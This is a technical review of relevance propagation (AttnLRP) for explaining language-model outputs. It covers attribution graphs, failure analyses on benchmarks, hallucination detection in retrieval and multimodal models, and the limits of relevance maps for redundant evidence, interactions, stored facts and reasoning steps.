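### Building attribution graphs in batches

One backward pass gives the relevance of every hidden state, but it doesn't show which earlier states that relevance passes to. Suppose a hidden state has the values (2, 1) and the target's gradient with respect to it is (3, −1). Its relevance is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. To divide this 5 among the states of an earlier layer, the method holds the gradient fixed and uses the weighted sum 3h₁ − h₂ as a new target. If one earlier state supplied (1.5, 0) and another supplied (0.5, 1), they receive 4.5 and 0.5. These two numbers are edges of the graph. In general,

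edge from i to j = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂(gⱼ · hⱼ) / ∂xᵢₖ

where xᵢ is the earlier state, hⱼ is the later one and gⱼ is the stored gradient.

Every later state is a separate target, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 backward passes for each pair of layers. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* reduces this number by handling several targets in parallel, since a GPU can process a batch of sequences without mixing them. The software fills a batch with identical copies of the earlier layer's states, runs them through the layers in between, and starts the backward pass from a different target in each copy. Using eight copies reduces the 1,000 passes to 125.

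The total arithmetic stays about the same. The time saved comes from GPU capacity that a single target would leave idle, and long prompts leave little of it idle. These are the times for Qwen3-0.6B on one A100 GPU:

| Prompt length | One target at a time | 8 targets | 16 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 tokens | 0.26 s | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| 252 tokens | 1.26 s | 0.14 s | 0.09 s |
| 754 tokens | 2.63 s | 0.77 s | 0.63 s |
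| 1,508 tokens | 6.23 s | 2.67 s | 3.45 s |

At 1,508 tokens, a batch of 16 was slower than a batch of 8 and used twice the memory. The agent tasks in the study averaged more than 12,000 tokens, so these timings are a poor guide to the compute needed at that length.

A full graph has too many edges to read, so the software drops states with an absolute relevance below 0.01. Between each pair of layers, it then keeps the largest edges until they account for 85 per cent of the absolute relevance. With edges of 5, 3, −1.5 and 0.5, it would keep the first three. The graph treats each hidden state as one number, the sum of the relevance over its dimensions. A state whose positive and negative relevance cancel is therefore dropped, even if both are large.

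### What the maps explained

The researchers collected failures from small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion parameters for GAIA2 and 0.6 billion for the rest:

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Average input | Met the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 tokens | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks with tools | 300 | 12,374 tokens | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 116 tokens | 40.7% |
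| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 169 tokens | 19.6% |

These rates imply about 55, 51, 37 and 53 usable cases. However, the paper's appendices give the full set of clean cases as 21 from IFEval, 17 from MATH and 19 from EvalPlus, less than half of what the rates imply. The percentages below may therefore be based on very few examples.

The researchers judged that the map alone explained most of the usable cases for IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. It explained 34 of the 57 cases in the appendices, which leave out GAIA2. Many MATH cases remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the 20th power is about "1.4", then generated "0" as the next digit instead of "1". A map can show which numbers the model drew on, but this mistake lies in the calculation. For such cases, the researchers suggest tracing individual neurons, which would also avoid losing information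 by summing over dimensions.

In the graph for another MATH case, most of the relevance went to the start-of-text marker and very little to the reasoning in the prompt. The researchers concluded that a bias inside the model had overridden the evidence. They may be right, but Qwen 3's relevance is known to skew towards the first token, which could produce the same result. Repeating the analysis on a model without this skew would help to settle the question.

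The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was too little relevance on words that should have mattered. In a check of 20 IFEval cases, 70 per cent had this pattern alone, 5 per cent had only too much relevance on unimportant words, and 25 per cent had both. One EvalPlus failure shows excess relevance on unimportant text. The model had to list the even digits between a and b, regardless of which was larger, but it began its loop with "range(a" instead of "range(min". The characters "(a" earlier in the prompt had high relevance for this choice, and much lower relevance in Qwen3-8B.

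#### Masking the most relevant tokens

To test the maps, the researchers masked tokens in order of relevance, on 60 failures, until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Failures where the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

So the words with the highest relevance did affect the error, and either LRP variant would have worked for this purpose. The paper calls the last column a "fix rate", but this overstates the result because any other token counts as a fix, including another wrong one. The paper also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen tokens, which would show how often damaging the text is enough to change the output.

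### The instruction not to use commas

One IFEval prompt asks for an itinerary for a trip to Japan, in the style of Shakespeare and without commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The researchers chose " and" as the replacement for the comma, so if the instruction to avoid commas had worked, its words should have negative relevance.

In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the word "commas" had no negative relevance, while in Qwen3-4B it was clearly negative. The researchers therefore classify the failure as too little weight on a relevant word. Plain gradients gave a less useful map, with the strongest scores on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean".

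The paper's appendix reports that, in the same case, AttnLRP assigned high importance to "not allowed" and "commas". Both descriptions can be true if "commas" had a large *positive* relevance, meaning that it pushed the model towards the comma it was supposed to prevent. This would be a different fault from ignoring the instruction, and it might need a different remedy, such as telling the model what to write instead.

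Replacing "commas" in the prompt with "semicolons" and measuring the logit difference again could distinguish the two. The difference should fall if the word "commas" had been making a comma more likely, and should hardly change if the model had ignored the word.

#### A case that needed a graph

In another IFEval case, the user wanted two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets, and asked the model to repeat the request first. The model repeated it correctly, but then wrote "First", the word that begins the next sentence of the prompt, instead of opening the brackets. The logit difference was 5.25.

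The map showed high positive relevance on the earlier "First" and substantial negative relevance on the brackets, so the model hadn't overlooked them. In the graph, the absolute relevance of both grew at a similar rate until layer 16, where that of the brackets jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook that of "First". After that, "First" passed large amounts of relevance to the final position at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the brackets did so only at layers 22 and 24.

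This shows the layers at which the two outputs competed, but not why "First" won. Because the logit difference was positive, it's unsurprising that the relevance favouring "First" was larger. The list of layers is useful because someone could patch the hidden states there and see whether the model opens the brackets. The study doesn't report such a test.

### How far the explanations generalise

The usable cases aren't typical failures. In most of the rejected IFEval and GAIA2 cases, the researchers found no single replacement token that would fix the answer. This requirement excludes many failures where the model lacked the ability to continue correctly, or where small errors built up over several steps. Even if the method explained every usable IFEval case, it would cover only about a fifth of all IFEval failures.

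The labels also depend on who reads the maps. At first, two annotators agreed on whether a map or graph explained the failure in 71 per cent of IFEval cases, 50 per cent of MATH cases and 47 per cent of EvalPlus cases. They agreed on the type of IFEval failure only 39 per cent of the time, whereas two people assigning the three types at random in the proportions given earlier (70, 5 and 25 per cent) would agree about 56 per cent of the time. After the annotators discussed their definitions, agreement rose to 88 per cent on whether the failure was explained and 83 per cent on its type, but the researchers measured this only on EvalPlus.

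A more basic problem is that the label "too little weight" partly restates the failure. The annotators knew that the model had broken an instruction, and if the instruction had carried enough weight, the case wouldn't be in the sample. The angle brackets show that the label doesn't follow automatically from a failure, but a fairer test would mix in maps of correct answers and ask annotators to pick out the failures without seeing the outputs.

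The researchers also tried to sort the failures automatically, using 23 attribution graphs. They grouped the graphs by how relevance built up through the layers and found three clusters, but these had almost no relation to whether the relevance came from the prompt, the start marker or the final position. At least at this scale, the graphs could not be used to classify errors automatically.

These results all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly with their reasoning mode switched off. Much larger models will probably follow an instruction about commas, and these results don't show whether their remaining failures would be as easy to interpret.

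### Does negative relevance show that a better model reasons better?

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* also examines the same failures in larger models. On IFEval, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B corrected most of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's errors. In the larger models, relevance was more negative in the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons and don't just exploit superficial cues.

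But the maps divide up the logit difference between the wrong token and its replacement. When a larger model prefers the replacement, that difference is negative, so one would expect the relevance to be mostly negative as well. (AttnLRP doesn't conserve relevance exactly, so the link is loose, but the paper's own appendix explains the negative totals by the corrected logit difference.) What could add evidence is where the change occurs. Take two hypothetical larger models:

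| | Instruction | Rest of request | Answer so far | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Larger model A | −4 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Larger model B | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

In a hypothetical case, both larger models correct the error by the same margin, but only model A does so through the instruction. The real results fall between these two models. Relevance on the instruction went from non-negative to clearly negative, which is modest evidence that the larger models used it. Relevance on the other two parts also became more negative, which could have many causes.

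The results from training are weaker. The researchers took failures from a checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Think after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and traced them through 12 checkpoints. Relevance dropped most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000. The logit difference dropped at the same times, as expected if relevance is a breakdown of the logit difference. Most of the change in relevance was outside the instruction.

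Selection exaggerates the improvement in both comparisons. If prompts are chosen because one checkpoint gets them wrong, almost any other checkpoint will do better on them, even if it's no better overall. This could account for part of the sharp early drop. The comparison by size has an additional bias because some replacement tokens came from the top ten of Qwen3-1.7B, so a larger model is likely to favour them partly because a larger model suggested them. Tracking prompts that the early checkpoint or smaller model got right would show how much improvement remains after accounting for this selection.

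### Detecting answers that the source doesn't support

Relevance can also be used to flag possible errors automatically, without anyone reading the relevance maps. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and puts them in the prompt, but the model may still make claims that the documents don't support. Hu, He and colleagues (2024) tried to detect such answers in *LRP4RAG* by computing the relevance of every context token to every generated token.

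The analysis used 989 questions from RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels, and answers from Llama-7B and Llama-13B. Answers supported by the context had a higher median relevance on it than unsupported answers, which suggests that the models rely more on what they learned in training when they make things up. The difference was too small to be of much use by itself. A threshold on average relevance classified about 60 per cent of answers correctly for Llama-7B and slightly fewer for Llama-13B. Since 590 of Llama-13B's 989 answers were supported, calling every answer supported would also be right about 60 per cent of the time for that model.

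Classifiers trained on the pattern of relevance did better on RAGTruth, reaching at best about 69 per cent accuracy for Llama-7B and 70 per cent for Llama-13B. They did much worse on 2,000 questions from another dataset, Dolly-15k. With answers from Qwen2.5-3B, the best classifier reached 64.2 per cent, while labelling every answer as supported would have given 63.3 per cent.

Hu and colleagues got their best results by combining relevance with a language model's assessment. They kept the 20 per cent of sentences with the highest average relevance and separately asked the model which sentences mattered most. They then had the model compare the two selections with each other and with the answer, and classify the answer as sound or unsound. This method scored 77.2 per cent on Dolly-15k, compared with 73.1 per cent for the best competing method, a probe on the model's hidden states.

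It's hard to tell how much of that gain comes from LRP. Removing the comparison between the answer and the relevance-based selection lowered accuracy to 71.5 per cent. Removing the comparison with the model's own selection, which needs no LRP, lowered it slightly more, to 70.2 per cent. Every version in this test still used relevance somewhere, so there is no accuracy figure for the method without it.

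Even with better propagation rules, relevance on the context would show how much the model used the text, which is only loosely connected to whether the answer is true. A model can draw heavily on a passage and combine its facts wrongly, or ignore the passage and answer correctly from memory. The backward pass that computes relevance also adds time. In 2024, it took 0.131 seconds per generated token, about three times as long as generating the token.

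### Changing the output during decoding

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, from May 2026, goes further and uses relevance to change what the model writes. It deals with models that take images or sound as well as text and sometimes describe things that aren't there. Its method is called LIME but is unrelated to the perturbation method of the same name.

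The model converts an image or recording into a series of tokens and reads them alongside the text. At each decoding step, the method computes AttnLRP scores for the next token and turns them into shares sᵢ with a softmax over all input tokens. It then searches for small changes to the keys and values in every layer that minimise

−(1/|P|) Σ log sᵢ + λ · KL

where the sum runs over the set P of image or sound tokens. The first term is small when these tokens have most of the relevance. KL measures how far the changes move the model's next-token probabilities, and λ, usually 0.1, sets the penalty for moving them. After seven optimisation steps, the model generates its token, and the method discards the changes and starts again. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

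On its own, the first term favours an even spread over the whole image. With two image tokens and one text token, shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 give a value of 1.75, and the value is lowest, at 0.69, when the shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In practice, the relevance became more concentrated. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of the image's relevance that fell inside the object in question rose from 27 to 35 per cent. The paper attributes this to the frozen model responding only to some changes, mostly along routes it already uses.

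#### Gains and controls

The method reduced errors on most tests, though by much less on the newer Qwen2.5-VL when answering questions:

| Test | Model | Normal decoding | With relevance guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this object in the image? (accuracy) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.8% | 87.9% |
| Same test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.3% | 86.4% |
| Caption sentences with an invented object | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.0% | 42.7% |
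| Same test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| Is this sound in the recording? (accuracy, random set) | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 56.2% | 63.4% |

LLaVA's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the image (recall fell from 75.2 to 72.0 per cent), so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall.

Varying which tokens the method favours gives the best evidence that relevance matters. On one set of questions about objects, LLaVA's accuracy was 83.2 per cent with normal decoding and 90.4 per cent with guidance towards the image. Guidance towards random tokens barely changed it, at 83.4 per cent, and guidance away from the image lowered it to 82.7 per cent. Guidance away from the object lowered it most, to 79.8 per cent.

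The paper describes this set as containing only objects that are present, which raises the worry that guidance just makes the model answer "yes" more often. The reported scores don't quite fit that description, because if every correct answer were "yes", an accuracy of 83.2 per cent would imply an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 91, but the paper reports 83.1. The main results are more reassuring, because the accuracy and F1 reported for their hardest questions imply that wrong "yes" answers fell from about 25 to 8 per cent, assuming that half the correct answers are "yes".

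Another analysis is less convincing. In a sample of 100 questions, the image's share of relevance rose by 0.121 where guidance corrected an answer and by only 0.031 where the answer stayed wrong. The researchers computed relevance for whichever answer the model gave, so the target changed whenever an answer changed from "no" to "yes". An image of a dog will naturally support "yes, there is a dog" more than "no". As with the larger Qwen3 models, part of the shift in relevance may result from the new output.

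The paper also argues that guidance can only redistribute relevance among tokens, because LRP conserves the total. But AttnLRP's softmax rule absorbs relevance, so changing the keys can also change how much relevance reaches the input.

#### The added time per token

The method is slow because every optimisation step has to compute relevance and then differentiate through that computation, which requires second derivatives. These measurements are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random set of object questions, and MemVR is a competing method that changes hidden states without using relevance:

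| Decoding | Seconds per token | Peak memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.33 | 26.2 GB | 83.5% |
| MemVR | 0.34 | 26.5 GB | 88.5% |
| Relevance guidance, 5 steps | 2.2 | 34.8 GB | 88.8% |
| Relevance guidance, 7 steps | 3.1 | 34.8 GB | 90.3% |

Relevance guidance with seven steps adds about 2.8 seconds to each token. A one-word answer is still quick, but a 150-token caption would take nearly eight minutes instead of 50 seconds. MemVR achieves almost three quarters of the accuracy gain with hardly any delay, so relevance guidance makes sense mainly for short answers where the last two percentage points of accuracy justify the wait.

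## What a relevance map leaves out

A relevance map can come from correct code, do well in removal tests and still mislead readers. It gives one number per token, and very different computations can produce the same numbers.

### Two passages with the same answer

Suppose that a model's score for an answer is

y = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

where each x is 1 if a passage stating the answer is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. With both passages present, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. If min(1, ·) counts as a single activation function, LRP's identity rule passes the relevance of 1 back to the sum, and the epsilon rule gives each passage 0.5. Leave-one-out gives each passage 0, because removing either one leaves the score at 1. Gradient times input also gives 0, because the function is flat where the sum is 2.

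These numbers answer different questions:

| Question | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the score came through this passage? (LRP) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How far would the score fall without it? (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0 |
| How does the score respond to a slight change in it? (gradient times input) | 0 | 0 |
| What would the score be with this passage alone? | 1 | 1 |

Either passage would have been enough on its own, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that a passage supplied half of what the model needed. The zeros also do not mean that the model ignored both passages.

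The 0.5 also depends on how the network computes the function. A network could compute the same output using the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When both inputs are 1, the ReLU returns zero and the whole output comes from the constant 1. That constant is a bias, so it absorbs all the relevance, and LRP gives both passages zero.

DeepLIFT, a related method described in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), avoids this problem by explaining how the output differs from its value on a reference input. If the reference has neither passage, DeepLIFT gives each passage a score of 0.5 in both versions of the network. But someone has to choose the reference, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) lists finding a good one as an open question.

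In a real prompt, two copies of the same passage may not share the relevance equally. If the model's attention heads attend only to the first copy, the second may receive almost no relevance. An editor who deletes the highlighted copy because it's out of date could then find that the model gives the same answer using the other copy.

When two sentences in the context both state the answer, methods that remove one sentence at a time, such as the one in *Attributing Response to Context*, would tend to miss both, so the test should remove them together. Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, because contexts in MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, average about 94 sentences, which makes 4,371 pairs. The ten sentences with the highest relevance make only 45 pairs. A text search for the answer should add any copies that are missing from those ten.

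### Words that matter only together

The same map can also come from evidence that works only in combination. In each row below, both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and LRP gives 0.5 to each input:

| Function | Loss without one input | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x₁ + x₂): either is enough | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2: each adds half | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ · x₂: both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |

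The last column compares the output in four conditions:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

A positive value means that the inputs do more together than their separate effects would suggest, and a negative value means that they overlap. (With three or more factors, LRP's shares can also depend on the order of multiplication.)

*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) gives the example of a film review that BERT classified as positive. Most of the words individually counted against that classification, but "not" and "bad" had a strong positive interaction. A reader who saw only the scores of single words would have trouble understanding why BERT classified the review as positive.

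Arora and colleagues cite a more general theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about attribution methods that are both complete (their scores add up to the change in output) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores). According to the theorem, such methods can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model responds to altered inputs. The theorem doesn't automatically cover AttnLRP, which loses relevance at the softmax, but the table shows that LRP can have the same problem.

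Second-order methods assign scores to pairs of inputs. One of them, BiLRP, extends LRP to explain why a model rates two texts as similar. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024), BiLRP accurately identified the matching nouns that should have produced the similarity, and it conserved relevance better than a method based on second derivatives. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) goes beyond pairs and assigns relevance to logical combinations of inputs, such as the presence of "not" *and* "bad".

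BiLRP works on a similarity score that is the dot product of two text vectors, Σₘ aₘbₘ. It runs LRP separately for each dimension of each vector and combines the results:

R(i, j) = Σₘ Rᵢ(aₘ) · Rⱼ(bₘ)

Here i is a token in the first text and j a token in the second. With 768 dimensions, the method requires 1,536 relevance maps, although software can compute many of them in a batch. It pairs tokens from one text with tokens from the other, so it doesn't directly show which words in one prompt jointly raised a next-token logit. A complete pairwise map for a 1,000-token prompt would have 499,500 entries, too many to read without heavy filtering.

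For a decoder, it's often simpler to test suspected interactions by removing parts of the prompt. With 20 sentences, you can measure the interaction between every pair in 211 forward passes: one on the full prompt, 20 with one sentence removed and 190 with two removed. This misses interactions among three or more sentences. Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of n components takes 2ⁿ forward passes, which is more than a million for 20 sentences.

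### Facts that come from the weights

When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", no word in the prompt states the answer. LRP still divides the score among the prompt's words, apart from what goes to biases and other losses. This is because the epsilon rule assigns the whole contribution x · w to the input x, even if the weight w holds the fact. High relevance on "France" therefore shows that the name served as a cue, not that the model read the answer there.

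ALTI-Logit shows part of this because, as Arras and colleagues explain, it lists the feed-forward layers' contributions at the final position separately. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 10, with 2 from attention and 8 from those layers. ALTI-Logit would assign 2 to the prompt and list the 8 separately, while LRP would assign all 10 to the prompt if no relevance were lost during propagation. The separate term is an imperfect measure of stored knowledge because feed-forward layers also process information from the prompt, and parametric heads contribute stored facts through attention.

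Removal tests on the prompt also can't show whether a fact came from the prompt or from the model's training, because removing the words that trigger recall lowers the answer's probability too. Jantsch and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that ask for a known fact. When they zeroed the tokens their method ranked highest, the area under the probability curve was 5.8, compared with 14.2 for a random order (lower means that the correct answer lost probability faster). The highest-ranked tokens affected the answer even though they didn't contain the facts.

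If the prompt contains a passage with the answer, replacing that answer with a false one shows whether the model *can* follow the passage. Deleting the answer but keeping the name shows whether it can answer from memory. If it can do both, the passage and the weights are redundant, like the two passages above, and neither test shows how much each contributed to the original output. Measuring those contributions would require leaving the prompt intact, switching off the retrieval heads and the parametric heads in separate runs, and comparing how far the answer's logit falls. This would still miss facts stored in the feed-forward layers unless the test included those layers.

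### The operation behind an answer

A relevance map shows which tokens contributed to a result, but not what the model did with them. Suppose a word problem contains the numbers 2 and 2, and the model answers 4 with high relevance on both. It may have added them, multiplied them or reproduced a memorized answer to a familiar problem. Changing one of the numbers to 3 would distinguish these possibilities, because the model would then answer 5, 6 or 4 respectively.

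Changing the inputs shows which operation the model performs, but not where it happens. To locate it, a researcher can use activation patching, which replaces hidden states with those from a run on different numbers, and check whether the answer changes as it should under that operation. The maps and graphs in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* left many mathematics failures unexplained, and these probably need this kind of follow-up.

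### Steps in written reasoning

When a reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps, a highly relevant step may not be one the answer needed. For example, a model might write "12 × 3 = 36", then "Check: 36 / 3 = 12", and then answer 36. The check could receive high relevance because it repeats 36, even though removing it would leave the first calculation in place.

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes sufficiency from necessity. A chain is sufficient if imposing it leads to the correct answer, and a step is necessary if the answer depends on it. To test necessity, the paper replaces a step and allows the later steps to change. If the later text stays fixed, it may still contain the step's result, so even an essential calculation can look unnecessary. However, the model may redo the missing calculation if it rewrites the later steps.

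Experiments that intervene on the text suggest that some parts of a model's reasoning have much more influence than others. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that sentences in which a model plans or backtracks tend to have an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small subset of steps affects the final prediction, and that many "decorative" steps are mixed in among them. The paper describes its test as approximate and says it may miss some causal routes. A step whose removal changes nothing might also be redundant, like either passage in the first example, rather than decorative.

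*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of each step on every later one. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one unit of the text (usually a sentence or step) and records the average log-probability of each remaining unit's tokens. It then fits a linear model to the changes. One run per deleted unit is enough to score all the later units.

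On four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, AttriCoT did better than the masking method from *Thought Anchors* and better than asking a language model which steps mattered. On grade-school mathematics problems, its lead over the masking method reached 15 to 30 per cent, depending on the model. The evaluation perturbed units and measured the effect, which probably suits a method that scores units by deleting them. Wei and colleagues didn't include LRP in the comparison.

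A second version of AttriCoT also deletes random pairs of units, which could reveal duplicate steps. But for a text with 50 units, it tests only 50 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so it would usually miss any particular duplicate.

The tokens with the highest scores may not be the ones that carry the meaning. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found large attribution scores on spaces and delimiters, as well as on the question. In one model, an indentation token ranked in the top 5 per cent of scores in 29.5 per cent of its occurrences. In an example from Gemma-4-E4B-it, intervening at a filler token with a strong score moved the output towards the counterfactual, so at least some of these scores reflected a real effect. Information about the reasoning may pass through tokens that mean nothing to a reader, so hiding punctuation to tidy a map could remove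 part of the explanation.

Even if a removal test supports the relevance scores for the prompt, it doesn't show whether the generated reasoning was necessary. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read images and text, blurs parts of the image or replaces words in the question but keeps the generated reasoning fixed. This tests the scores on the input but not the reasoning steps.

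To test LRP on reasoning steps, a researcher could compute each step's relevance to the final answer and then run two tests. The first deletes the step but keeps the later text fixed, which measures the step's direct effect. The second replaces the step and regenerates the rest several times, which shows whether the model can reach the answer without it. If a highly relevant step has no effect in either test, the researcher could then remove it together with any other step that contains the same result.

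### Models with closed weights

LRP needs a model's weights and activations, so outsiders can't run it on a model they can reach only through an API. A company can run LRP on its own closed models, but others couldn't check the maps without similar access. Outsiders can run LRP on an open model that gives similar answers, but the maps would explain only the open model, which may use different evidence. Removing the same passages from both models' prompts and comparing the effects would show whether the open model is a reasonable stand-in.

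Some questions about sources can be answered without access to the model's internals. AttriCoT needs only log-probabilities, although the service has to provide them for text that the user supplies. In *Tokengeist*, a baseline that removed parts of a conversation scored between 65.1 and 67.0 for finding the links between turns, while the paper's own method with attention scores scored between 65.7 and 73.0. Working without the model's internals therefore gave modestly worse results on that task.

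If a service returns only text, a user can still test a passage's influence by asking the question repeatedly with and without it and comparing how often the answer appears. Small effects are hard to detect this way. If the answer appears in 80 of 100 runs with the passage and 75 of 100 without it, the difference is within ordinary sampling noise. This test also can't replace LRP for studying attention heads or neurons.

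The largest model with a published AttnLRP run appears to be the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, in the 2024 benchmark of time and memory. The accuracy tests by Achtibat and colleagues included Mixtral 8x7b, which has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion for each token. Jantsch and colleagues tested faithfulness on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which uses all 32 billion parameters for every token. This counts as a test of AttnLRP only if their method is the same one under another name. Much larger open models exist, and repeating the removal tests on one of them would show whether AttnLRP stays accurate at that scale.
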